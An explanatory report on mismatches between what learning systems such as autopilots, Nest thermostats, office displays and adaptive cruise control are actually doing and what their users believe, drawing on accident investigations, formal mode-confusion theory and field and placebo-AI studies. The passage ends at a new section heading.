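# Mismatches between a learning system's state and users' beliefs about it

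## What does it mean to be wrong about a learning system's state?

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour depends partly on data it has received, not only on rules its designers wrote. Examples include spam filters, film recommenders, predictive keyboards, some thermostats and large chatbots. Some keep changing while people use them, while others finished learning before release and change only when the maker ships a replacement. The two kinds can look much the same to users, who have to predict what a system will do next without seeing most of what determines its behaviour.

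Engineers encountered a version of this problem well before machine learning became common. Autopilots with several modes repeatedly surprised pilots because the cockpit did not make it obvious which mode was active. Researchers who studied these cases, mostly in human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), developed a vocabulary and one fairly exact theory. The vocabulary applies quite well to learning systems, but the theory applies less well.

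### What system state consists of

A system's state is everything inside it that determines how it will respond next. A light switch is either on or off, but the state of a modern AI product has at least five layers, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals encounters all of them.

The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They let the chatbot give a sensible roasting time for a chicken. Stored memory is the notes the product keeps about a user and feeds back to the model in later sessions, such as a line from March recording a walnut allergy. The context is the text the model receives for the current response, such as a recipe the user pasted in ten minutes ago and the questions asked since. Settings are options that the user or the provider can change, such as metric units or short answers. The version is the release of the model and of the product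 around it, which the provider may have replaced overnight.

Now suppose the chatbot suggests a pesto with walnuts. Somebody may have cleared the stored memory or turned off the setting that lets the model use it. Or perhaps the note did reach the model, but last night's new version gives such notes less weight. These causes need different remedies, even though the user sees the same answer in each case.

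*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a paper mostly about catastrophic risk, distinguishes between parameters, context and external memory in the same way. Training changes the parameters. Typing something into a conversation does not itself store it in the parameters, although the surrounding system may save it elsewhere.

### Responding is not adapting

An ordinary thermostat responds to the weather but doesn't learn. Set to 20 degrees, it might switch the furnace on when the room falls to 19.5 and off when the room reaches 20.5. The furnace runs for hours on a cold night and hardly at all on a mild one, but the rule stays the same. Sienicki and Sienicki use the thermostat to make the point that responsiveness alone is not evidence of learning.

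Adaptation, by contrast, is a lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by data it has received. A rough test is to put the system back into the same situation after it has received plenty of data and see whether it behaves differently. The ordinary thermostat at 19.5 degrees does what it did last winter, but one that had learned the household's habits might not.

The test identifies adaptation in most cases. A chatbot that answers differently after reading a pasted recipe is only responding, because a new conversation starts without the recipe. A chatbot that saves a note about the walnut allergy has adapted, because the note outlasts the conversation, even though the chatbot's parameters haven't changed. Turning the thermostat up to 22 changes its state, but this isn't adaptation, because a person changed the setting.

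### Mental models, accurate and otherwise

A mental model is what a user believes about how a system works and how it will behave. The psychologist Donald Norman set out the idea in a 1983 chapter, "Some Observations on Mental Models", excerpted by the online library Perlego. Norman found that these models are incomplete and unstable (people forget the details), and that people are poor at "running" them, or working out in their heads what the machine would do. He also thought that a model usually isn't technically accurate and doesn't need to be, as long as it works for the person who holds it.

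Beliefs about the ordinary thermostat show that a belief's accuracy can differ widely from its usefulness. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) drew on in-depth interviews and found two rival theories. In the feedback theory, which engineers hold, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. In the valve theory, it works like a tap, so turning it further makes the heat come faster. Although the thermostat has only one dial and follows a fixed rule, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

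A false belief like this does not always matter. Someone who holds the valve theory but sets the dial to 20 and leaves it there will never make a bad prediction. If the same person comes home to a cold house, they may turn the dial to 27 to warm it faster, but the house will warm at the usual speed and then get too hot. In this report, "mismatch" refers only to the second case, where a difference between the system's state and the user's mental model leads the user to a wrong prediction or action.

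### The Strasbourg crash

Mode confusion is a mismatch in which the user thinks a machine is operating under one set of rules when it is operating under another. The standard example is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 on the night of 20 January 1992. The plane was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg when it hit a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

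The A320's autopilot gave pilots two ways to command a steady descent. They dialled a rate in hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed (VS) mode, or a slope in degrees in flight path angle (FPA) mode. Both modes used the same knob and small window, so "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, while "3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute on this approach. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the digits in the window were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode.

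The recorders and the wreckage show much of what happened. The captain had correctly worked out the 3.3-degree slope and announced it in his briefing, and the descent began at the right place. The aircraft then descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the proper rate, and the Commission of Investigation concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in VS mode throughout. Neither pilot corrected the descent in the minute or so before impact. They were talking about lining up with the runway and configuring the aircraft. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed the airspeed increasing and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was increasing.

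The investigators had to infer what the crew believed about the vertical mode, because the voice recorder caught no remark about it from either pilot. In the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), they wrote that they could not establish the reason for the steep descent with certainty, but they rated two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the captain thought he had selected FPA mode, but had either forgotten to switch or pressed an identical button nearby that changed the altitude units. In the second, he knew he was in VS mode but dialled "33" mechanically because he remembered that number from the briefing. The investigators considered a fault in the control panel very improbable but did not rule it out.

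Only the first explanation is a mode confusion. In the second, the captain was right about the mode but failed to think about what the number would do in it. Retellings tend to lose this distinction. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, state that the pilots confused the two modes, and *Airbus A320-111*, the summary in the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident library, upgrades the wrong-mode error to "highly probable". The mode explanation has some independent support. Instructors reported the slip fairly often in training, and the Commission of Investigation estimated from reported incidents that crews failed to notice it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. Still, either error would have led to the same knob movement and the same descent. Someone who sees only the wrong action usually cannot tell which wrong belief lay behind it, or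 whether there was a definite belief at all.

The investigators were less hesitant about the design. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) warned that a crew glancing at such displays could form "a wrong mental picture of the state of the automatic devices", and asked for an unambiguous display of the target value. According to the FAA, the manufacturer's later displays show "-3300" in VS mode where the old ones showed "-33".

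### Two state machines side by side

Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, noticed that nobody had defined mode confusion exactly, despite all the research on it. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), their first attempt at a definition, opens with the example of a cordless phone. Lifting the ringing handset from its cradle answers the call, so a person who then presses the receiver button out of habit cuts the caller off. The fuller 2004 version builds the definition in steps.

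A user cannot look inside the machine, so the analyst starts by listing events the user can observe, such as a button press, a light or a movement. The analyst then describes the machine as a state machine, meaning a set of states plus rules for which event leads to which state and what the machine does during the transition. A "state" here is a potential future behaviour, so two states differ only if the machine may behave differently from that point on.

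The user's mental model gets the same treatment and becomes a second state machine. Whenever an event occurs, both take a step, the real one in the world and the imagined one in the user's head. Because people miss things, the comparison is between the machine as the user perceives it and the machine as the user expects to perceive it. Finally the analyst discards every distinction that makes no difference to safety. The states left over are the modes. (Whether a robot's wheels are about to turn 30 degrees or 35 may not matter for avoiding an obstacle, and then the two states make one mode.)

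The comparison itself uses an idea from the mathematics of software specification. A *trace* is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A *failure* is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process may refuse after s. A process P then *refines* a process S if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

P refines S if P never does anything that S excludes and never refuses anything that S guarantees. Here, P is the machine as the user perceives it and S is the user's expectation of it, both restricted to what matters for safety. A mode confusion exists if and only if P does not refine S.

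A car's cruise control is a simple example. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe an incident in which Degani set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour on a rainy night and later pressed the accelerator to go 60. After about ten miles, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the pedal on the exit ramp to coast, but when the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. He lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

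A simpler version of that system might have only two modes, *standby* and *engaged*. A driver might instead mistakenly believe that pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control the way braking does.

| Event | The car | The driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses "set" at 40 mph | engaged; holds 40 | engaged; holds 40 |
| Driver presses the accelerator | engaged; speeds up | standby; speeds up |
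| Driver releases the pedal and speed falls to 40 | engaged; holds 40 | standby; goes on slowing |

The sequence "set, accelerate, release, hold 40" is a trace of the car but not of the driver's model. The first condition therefore fails, so there is a mode confusion, and the designer can use the sequence to locate it. The modes diverge at the second event, but the driver sees nothing unexpected until the third. Bredereke and Lankenau include the same kind of delay in their own abstract example, where the modes diverge after the second input and the user finds out after the fourth.

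The refinement runs in only one direction, so a driver can be uninformed without being wrong. A driver who thinks "it may hold 40 or it may keep slowing, I'm not sure" has a model that allows both outcomes, and neither would contradict it. Other researchers had required the two machines to match exactly, but Bredereke and Lankenau prefer to distinguish ignorance from confusion.

They tried the method on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user and steers around obstacles. Lankenau, who had driven it extensively, supplied the mental model. A program that searches every possible sequence of events checked roughly 100,000 states. Among other things, it found that Lankenau had wrongly come to assume that the wheels always straightened when the chair stopped. The user could in fact steer at a standstill, which matters in tight spaces, where the wheels may need to be fully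 turned before the chair moves. After corrections to the models, the program proved that no further confusions remained. The proof covers one expert user, who was also an author of the paper, and holds only as long as his mental model does not change.

One reasonable objection is that this account puts too much weight on the user's model. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Bredereke and Lankenau quote, argued that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. The cruise control partly supports this. Andre and Degani point out that its switches looked the same whether the system was only on or was engaged but overridden by the accelerator. To tell which, even a driver who knew the rules perfectly had to remember what had happened ten miles back.

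### Where learning strains the method

The definition still applies to learning systems, because if a state is a potential future behaviour, it does not matter whether a programmer or a training process produced that behaviour, but the check is difficult to carry out.

Comparing two state machines requires writing both down. This is feasible for conventional machines because most past use has no lasting effect on their state. A cruise control that drivers have used fifty times is, once switched off, in the same state as one fresh from the factory. A learning system is built so that past use changes how it behaves later. After a year in two different inboxes, two copies of one spam filter will treat the same message differently, and nobody could have listed in advance all the states they might have reached.

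The resulting states also have no names. The labels "VS" and "FPA" were printed too small, but a state like "has come to treat brief messages from strangers with an attachment as junk" has no short label at all. Without one, a designer has nothing obvious to display, and a user has no word for what to ask about.

Learning also makes a system's manual less useful. Bredereke and Lankenau recommend documenting a machine's behaviour explicitly and deriving the training material from that document. For a system that adapts, such a manual describes only how it behaved at first and perhaps how it learns. They also assume that the user's mental model does not change during the analysis, which they call a "rather strong" assumption. With a learning system, the machine can change too. The user may not see some of the events that change it, such as a relative using the same account or the maker retraining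 the model.

The method can become usable again when the question is coarse enough. If all that matters is whether learning is on or off, the system again has two named modes. How much of the cockpit theory applies therefore depends on what the user is wrong about.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A user can be wrong about *what the system has learned*. For example, a user marks three messages from a shop as spam. The filter learns to block a phrase in their subject lines, but the user assumes that it now blocks the shop. The next week, it hides a friend's invitation that uses the same phrase. The user knows that the filter learns and what it learns from, but is still wrong about the result. Errors of this kind are most harmful when the learned state is unlisted and has no name.

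A user can also be wrong about *whether the system is still learning*. One person keeps correcting a translation app, unaware that its maker froze the parameters before release. Another assumes that a film recommender has stopped learning the household's tastes, lets a visiting nephew use it for a weekend, and gets cartoon recommendations for a month. Owners of learning thermostats can make both mistakes with the same device.

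Users can also be wrong about *what the system learns from*. Suppose a video service gives more weight to how long people watch than to the buttons they press. A viewer who watches irritating clips to the end and then presses "dislike" on each one believes this teaches the service to stop showing them, but the service receives mostly evidence of interest. Knowing that the service learns does not help this viewer, and may make things worse, since that knowledge is why they bother to press the button.

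The remaining kind concerns *which version or setting is active*, and it most resembles the cockpit cases. Strasbourg belongs here if the first of the Commission's explanations is right. A chatbot user makes the same kind of mistake by assuming an answer came from the provider's strongest model when the service passed the question to a smaller one, or by relying on a stored memory that is switched off. The provider can list and name these states, so the check with two state machines applies almost unchanged, but the provider also decides whether users see the names.

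## Why do people misread devices that learn from their behaviour?

Many Americans misunderstood the ordinary thermostat even though it followed one fixed rule. In October 2011, Nest Labs began selling the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It created its own schedule and kept revising it.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a learning thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording their comings and goings, the temperature changes they made and their reactions to the device. Once a week they sent in screenshots of the schedule and of the Energy History, a log of when the heating or cooling had run. The researchers could therefore compare what people believed with what the thermostat had done.

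The two features that mattered most were Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. Auto-Schedule built a timetable from the temperature changes that people made by hand. It produced a first version in about a week and then kept adjusting it. Owners could edit the schedule or turn the feature off, but the maker did not publish the algorithm. Auto-Away used a motion sensor in the wall unit. If nobody moved within range for about two hours, the thermostat switched to an energy-saving temperature that the owner had chosen. As Yang and Newman describe them, only Auto-Schedule adapted, while Auto-Away applied a fixed rule to new input. Their participants did not always distinguish between the two.

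### What went wrong in the homes

One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down because she disliked the heat. The thermostat then treated the lower temperature as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers, adding that his household did not follow a fixed schedule.

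Another participant had the opposite complaint. This person set the temperature to 75°F for the evening, wanted it to stay there at least that night, and called the Nest "arrogant" for changing it back.

Other people could not tell what stage the learning had reached. One wrote in his diary that he did not know whether it had finished. He also wondered whether the thermostat waited for somebody to come home before resuming the schedule, or could predict their return. He concluded that setting the schedule himself would be easier. Another participant, who lived with two other people, wanted to know how much data the Nest needed, whether hourly changes would confuse it, and what happened when several people adjusted it.

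A man working at home noticed that the house was getting uncomfortably warm. His thermostat's Auto-Away feature had come on and let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He set it back to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off. He wasn't sure this would solve the problem, so for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, he was uninformed rather than confused, because his mental model allowed that switching the feature off might or might not work, but the uncertainty still led him to make six unnecessary walks. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected it to go wrong again.

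One participant, who had owned a Nest thermostat for nine months, deleted all the temporary changes that had crept into his schedule. After that, the thermostat stopped adding new ones, and he ended up entering everything by hand. He could not explain what had happened, but thought it was "probably my fault" because the learning had worked until he deleted the settings.

Despite these misunderstandings, most participants liked the Nest, mainly for its looks, its display and the phone app. Yang and Newman list nine people who thought it remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures, while people who changed the temperature to suit the situation tended to have more trouble.

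### Workarounds, and doubts about energy

Few people gave up on the learning features. Some tidied the thermostat's schedule by hand when it filled up with small changes. One man had played with the dial constantly in the first week and found that the schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Another wrote his own schedule because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from relatives who, he thought, set the temperature too high or too low. Many people checked the schedule now and then for anything odd.

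The checking took effort, and its benefit was unclear. Most people had expected to save energy, but many could not say whether they had. If people adjust a learning device for comfort, it will learn to make them comfortable. One participant thought his Nest kept the house warm for longer than he would have by hand. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed at least once to come on while everybody was out. In the most convincing case of saving, a man read in the Energy History that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day and raised the setting by one degree, after which it ran for six or seven. Yang and Newman had no comparison group for energy use, so their study leaves open whether the Nest saved energy.

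The sample was also unusual. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and many worked in software or design. The participants were fairly affluent and keen on new technology. They may understand a learning device better than most buyers, so the confusion could well be worse among other users. But people who adjust a thermostat for fun also give it more odd data to learn from.

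### Guessing how an office display worked

The Nest's maker kept the algorithm secret, so Yang and Newman could not check their participants' theories in detail. In an earlier study, *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) could do so because they had built the system themselves. They put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed a colour between red and green to indicate how interruptible the manager was. The managers' direct reports had to read the screens, and eight of them completed the six-week study. None had any background in programming or machine learning.

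In a three-month training phase, the software had asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were. It matched the answers to signals such as keyboard and mouse activity, the windows open on the computer, and sound in the room. The resulting models agreed with 94% to 98% of the managers' reports in a standard cross-check. Tullio and colleagues then froze the models so that they could compare people's beliefs with a system that wasn't changing. Their study of how people understood this system therefore doesn't show whether people can follow a system while it is learning.

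The researchers interviewed the direct reports once before installing the screens and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked what the system sensed and how it turned that into a colour. Beliefs about the sensors changed considerably. People named about as many correct sensors in the last week (2.0 on average) as in the first (2.1), but they had dropped many of the wrong ones. Their reasons for dropping a sensor were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they were "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

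Beliefs about how the system worked hardly changed. Two people thought it followed a list of yes-or-no rules, and two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance. Three thought it compared current activity with a past average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed the manager was setting the colour by hand from inside the office. When the screen showed red although the manager was free, this participant assumed the manager had finished her work but not yet pressed the key.

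Half the group had screens that also listed up to three signals behind the current colour. The lists made no measurable difference to the accuracy of people's beliefs. Participants tended to forget a newly learned sensor by the next interview, and the one who believed in manual control took the list to be the manager's justification for the colour. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the information was too low-level because it named the inputs without explaining how the system related them to its training. With eight people, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The belief in manual control still illustrates why experience alone may not correct a mental model, because someone who thinks a person chooses the colour can explain almost any colour they see.

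### Actions without reasons

In both studies, the machine could detect what people did but not why. The father turned the temperature down because his daughter was visiting. The thermostat received only a lower number and a time of day, so it treated a change meant for her visit as a daily one. This mistake is closely related to spurious correlation, in which a pattern in the data fails to hold elsewhere. The office display could detect talking but not its subject, which the direct reports used to judge whether to interrupt. They could walk in during a chat about last night's football, but not during a business call.

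More sensors would help a little. Yang and Newman point out that the Nest could have considered who was home, or humidity and sunshine, and that owners had no convenient way to mark which changes it should remember. They doubt that better data would solve the problem, because some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. This seems right for the visit, since a sensor might detect one more person in the house but not that she was pregnant or when she was leaving.

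The user has the reverse problem. The father knew why he had turned the temperature down, but he could not see what the thermostat had learned from it. When someone turns up the dial on an ordinary thermostat, the furnace starts soon afterwards and nothing else changes. A learning thermostat also produces a second effect, often days later, which the immediate one can hide.

A smaller system shows how this works, because its designers published the learning rule. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, built a heating controller called Squid for homes where the price of energy changes every half hour. It chooses the target temperature *T* from the current price *p*:

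*T* = *b* + *s* × *p*

Here *b* is the temperature the user would supposedly want if energy were free, and *s* is the user's sensitivity to price. Squid starts with *b* = 22 and *s* = −0.245. Whenever the user picks a temperature, Squid updates both numbers using Bayesian linear regression. It treats the choice as one noisy measurement of the user's taste, so it moves the numbers only part of the way towards values that fit the choice.

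Suppose prices are in pence per kilowatt-hour, and on the first day somebody with a cold turns the heating up to 22 degrees when the price is 10p. Under the published equations, *b* rises to about 22.4 and *s* to about −0.206.

| Price | Target before the adjustment | Target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | 19.6°C | 20.3°C |
| 20p | 17.1°C | 18.3°C |

The user sees none of this at first, because the controller holds the chosen 22 degrees for a while before the model takes over again. The larger change is also at 20p, a price at which the user never adjusted anything. On a later evening when the price is high, the room is a degree warmer than it would have been. By then the cold has gone, and nothing in the room shows that it caused the extra warmth.

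Squid's users could look all this up in charts. McAreavey and colleagues followed 18 people in ten households for seven weeks in early 2023 and found no one with a wrong idea of what the system predicted, but they saw little sign that people understood how it updated. Most knew that it learned from their adjustments, but several forgot this while making one. As one put it, "you can think you're in the moment now". The researchers suspect that this was partly because their button was labelled "Save", whereas an earlier system had used "Save & Learn".

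### Which of my actions did that?

A user who notices a change still has to work out which past action caused it. Somebody who adjusts a thermostat three times a day has 21 possible causes to consider after a week, not counting anything that other people in the house did. One Nest owner found that Auto-Away had stopped coming on. He suspected that he and his wife had pressed the thermostat so often to show they were at home that it had learned to stop using Auto-Away. Months later, he decided that the device was badly placed to detect people. Both explanations fitted what he had seen. Few people would do what was needed to choose between them, which was to change one thing, leave the rest alone and wait.

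A device's rule for learning can change over time. According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, a help page for older Nest models, the thermostat at first adds every adjustment to its schedule. Once the initial learning is complete, a change has to recur on more than one day to affect the schedule. A turn of the dial that changes the schedule in the first week may therefore not change it in the sixth month. This could explain both complaints that the Nest learned too readily and complaints that it resisted change. According to the same page, Auto-Schedule doesn't alter entries that people make by hand. If the 2012 software worked in a similar way, which is uncertain, the man who blamed himself may have had a thermostat that had finished its initial learning and was leaving his own entries in place.

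Users don't investigate changes they don't notice. Nesta's *The future of heat* describes a UK trial in early 2025 in which the organisers remotely raised and then lowered the temperature settings of 58 participants' homes by one degree, and many participants did not notice. Those heating systems were following instructions rather than learning, but a learned change of one degree would presumably feel the same.

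Such errors can last a long time. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, went back to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation. Many people had not looked at the schedule or the Energy History for more than six months. When the researchers asked them to look, people in four of the nine households found that the thermostat was not doing what they had believed, which they might never have discovered otherwise. One man learned that it had been cooling the house through a weekend when he and his wife were away. Another learned that one of his two Nests had no schedule at all, although its learning feature was on. A third participant, who had not checked for about a year, said he trusted the device partly because it lit up when he put his hand near it.

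### Three proposals from the Nest study

Yang and Newman proposed three design directions but did not build or test any of them. *Exception flagging* would let people mark an adjustment that the device should ignore, while it kept learning from ordinary ones. The father could have marked his daughter's visit. The programming would be simple, but people may not realise at the time that they are doing something exceptional. They might find it easier to say so afterwards, but then the designer has to decide when the device should ask.

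*Incidental intelligibility* means explaining the system in small pieces, inside tasks that people are already doing. The rationale is that Nest owners wanted to understand the learning only when something went wrong. A thermostat could, for instance, show what it will remember when someone turns the dial. Some caution is warranted because the office workers had explanations in front of them at the door and remembered little. However, those explanations listed sensors, not the consequences of what people had just done.

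The third proposal, *constrained engagement*, is that users should need to give the device only occasional, thoughtful attention. Yang and Newman thought the Nest got this mostly right, because its design made people want to look at the Energy History and act on it. But most people had lost interest by the return visits, which weakens that judgement. In the later paper, Yang and colleagues suggest that the device might have to start some exchanges itself, if it can do so without annoying users.

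### Do the findings hold for newer devices?

The current Nest shows users more about its learning than the 2011 model did. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, a message appears when the thermostat is learning from an adjustment, and the phone app reports changes to the schedule. Owners can choose to approve changes first, and they can erase what the thermostat has learned. The message comes close to incidental intelligibility. But the page describes no way to exempt a single adjustment, so an owner who changes the temperature for a guest would have to reject a later suggestion, edit the schedule or switch the learning off. Even with learning off, the temperature may still change when people come and go, because a separate setting controls that, according to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*.

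Nobody appears to have repeated the Nest study on these models, so it is unclear how much the messages help. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies related to home heating, still lists wrongly inferred preferences among the causes of automatic control that is inappropriate or hard to correct. The review covers both old and new research, so it shows that the problem is well known, but not that it is equally common today. Three studies of smart-home users in *Connecting the dots* (2025) found that people's mental models were often incomplete and that interfaces hid the connections between devices. However, the participants were responding to written scenarios, and the problem was how devices connect, not how they learn.

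The closest recent parallel is a cruise control that learns from the driver's corrections at particular places on a route. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, who are largely Porsche engineers, tested it in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026). If the car plans to take a stretch at 70 km/h and the driver presses the accelerator to reach 80, it will aim for roughly 75 next time. When the driver changes the set speed with a lever instead, the system copies the change in full.

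In a driving simulator, 43 people drove the same route with the ordinary version and then with the learning one. Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time affected by new corrections fell from 55% to 23%. But the most common criticism was that the car did not explain its behaviour. It could display a set speed of 70 while driving faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Several drivers preferred the learned speeds but gave the ordinary version a higher overall rating, mainly for this reason. The system also learned from accidental inputs, and the affected drivers found it irritating to overwrite what it had learned.

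Many of these drivers did work out what the system was doing, which fits the explanation based on delay. A lap took about three and a half minutes, and the effect of a correction appeared at the same bend on the next lap, so drivers could easily connect the two. On real roads, days might pass between a correction and its effect. The drivers also knew beforehand that the functions would adjust to them in some way, and the session lasted only an hour. The result is encouraging about what people can learn from quick feedback, but it cannot replace a field study.

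Software updates also complicate longer studies of cars. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stopped recruiting Tesla drivers after 17 interviews, partly because new software kept arriving and later participants might have been describing a different system. In cars that keep a lasting memory of the driver, a change in behaviour could come from the memory, new software or the driver. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a traceable record of each kind of change, so that people can find the cause when things get worse.

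A language model can also record what people do without recording why, even when it has the general knowledge to guess why a glass has moved from the kitchen to a bedside table. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, tested this in simulated households where one resident fell ill for ten days and then recovered. A language model wrote nightly notes about where a robot had seen things. A week after the recovery, the memories held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none of them mentioned the illness. Most said the object was there at a certain time of day or "always", much as the Nest had done with the daughter's visit.

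When the researchers also told the model about the illness, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would be, but in seven of eight runs a later nightly revision deleted the cause from the notes. These households had no human users, but the result raises a practical problem for exception flagging, because a resident who had explained the situation once would probably assume that the robot still had the explanation.

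## Do people see learning where there is none?

The Nest thermostat did learn, and its owners were mostly wrong about what it had learned or when. People make similar mistakes about systems that learn nothing. Researchers can isolate these mistakes fairly well, because if they build a random or fixed system and describe it as intelligent, they know that any adaptation people report did not come from the system.

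### A mood meter driven by chance

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the page, the "E-meter", moved as they typed. The researchers told them that an intelligent algorithm was judging how positive or negative the writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. Because it did not react to words like "is" and "the", it seemed to respond to the meaningful ones.

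The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several people had tested it as they wrote. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and inferred that the algorithm associated family and trust with good things. If each movement is roughly a coin toss, anyone who tries two words has about a one in four chance of seeing both come out as expected. (This participant did find other evidence that the meter was wrong.)

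People also made excuses for the meter. "I did not give it enough to work with," wrote one. Another called it "somewhat inaccurate" at the start of an answer and "rather accurate" by the end. A third thought their text deserved a nearly neutral score rather than the very negative one it got, but added that the week had in fact been hard. Three of the 12 wrote as if the algorithm could detect their real feelings behind the text.

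This was a small pilot. The researchers recruited the first four participants from their own contacts and adjusted the system after each one to make it more convincing. No group knew the meter was random, so the ratings don't show how much the word "intelligent" contributed. The excuses are more informative because they show how a belief can survive a reading that contradicts it.

### Puzzles that never adapted

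Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) included a comparison group in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. In their first online experiment, 255 people (after exclusions) solved the same 20 anagrams in random order, and the difficulty did not adapt to any of them. The comparison group expected no adaptation. The researchers told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones, and a third that an AI would read their stress through the webcam and adjust the difficulty.

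Afterwards, participants rated how well the puzzles had adapted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.5 in the group that expected no adaptation, 4.3 in the group that expected a response to errors and 4.0 in the webcam group. The webcam group was also most inclined to say that the puzzles had responded to their stress, so people tended to perceive the kind of adaptation they had heard about. But the description moved the average by less than a point, and because 4 is the middle of the scale, the typical participant was closer to undecided than convinced.

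The second group could have discovered the deception by checking whether an easier puzzle followed each mistake. Kosch and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember evidence that fits one's beliefs. The words had between three and eight letters, so short ones must sometimes have followed a mistake by chance, and participants would have remembered these more readily than the long ones.

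In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without. They solved about 24 both times but still rated their performance higher with the AI.

### Does the belief improve performance?

If people try harder or concentrate better when they believe an AI is helping, their belief could become partly true. The best evidence for this comes from *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), a laboratory study of 66 people. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to say which of two letters it was. For half the trials, they believed an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers.

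When the sham AI was supposedly active, participants responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 without it, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Practice made a larger difference, as participants were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. The gain with the sham AI was no bigger among those who said afterwards that they had believed in it, which counts slightly against the idea that belief caused the gain.

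Kloft and colleagues had told half the participants that the AI was unreliable, had worsened people's performance and raised their stress. These participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, all 90 participants read the negative description, and some had to pass a comprehension test before continuing. This group no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but remained mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance. A warning that people have clearly understood seems to help, but only partly.

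In the newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse in three rounds. The researchers told them that the mouse was plain in one round, had "predictive AI" in another, and responded to a biosensor under their left hand in the remaining one. They also staged a small connection error to make the AI more believable. Expected performance rose from 3.6 out of 7 with the plain mouse to about 5.6 with either AI version.

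Their main measure of actual performance was throughput, which combines speed and accuracy. In its basic form, throughput is the difficulty of a target divided by the time taken to reach it, where a target of width *W* at distance *D* has a difficulty of log₂(2*D*/*W*) bits. The three averages, 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second, did not differ meaningfully. Ratings of workload and usability did not reliably change either. With 28 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

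In interviews, however, students described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster". One liked not having to move their hand as far, and a few said it overshot the target. The mouse and its settings were identical throughout, so the changes they described in the cursor had not happened. Several students wondered whether practice explained the improvement, but none suspected deception, even when the interviewer raised the possibility.

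A label can affect how people judge a product even if it doesn't mention AI. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of products, including chatbots, that differed only in colour, font and an "old" or "new" label. Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". People can therefore perceive a difference between versions when there is none, so a complaint that a chatbot has got worse may not mean that it has changed.

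### Sliders connected to nothing

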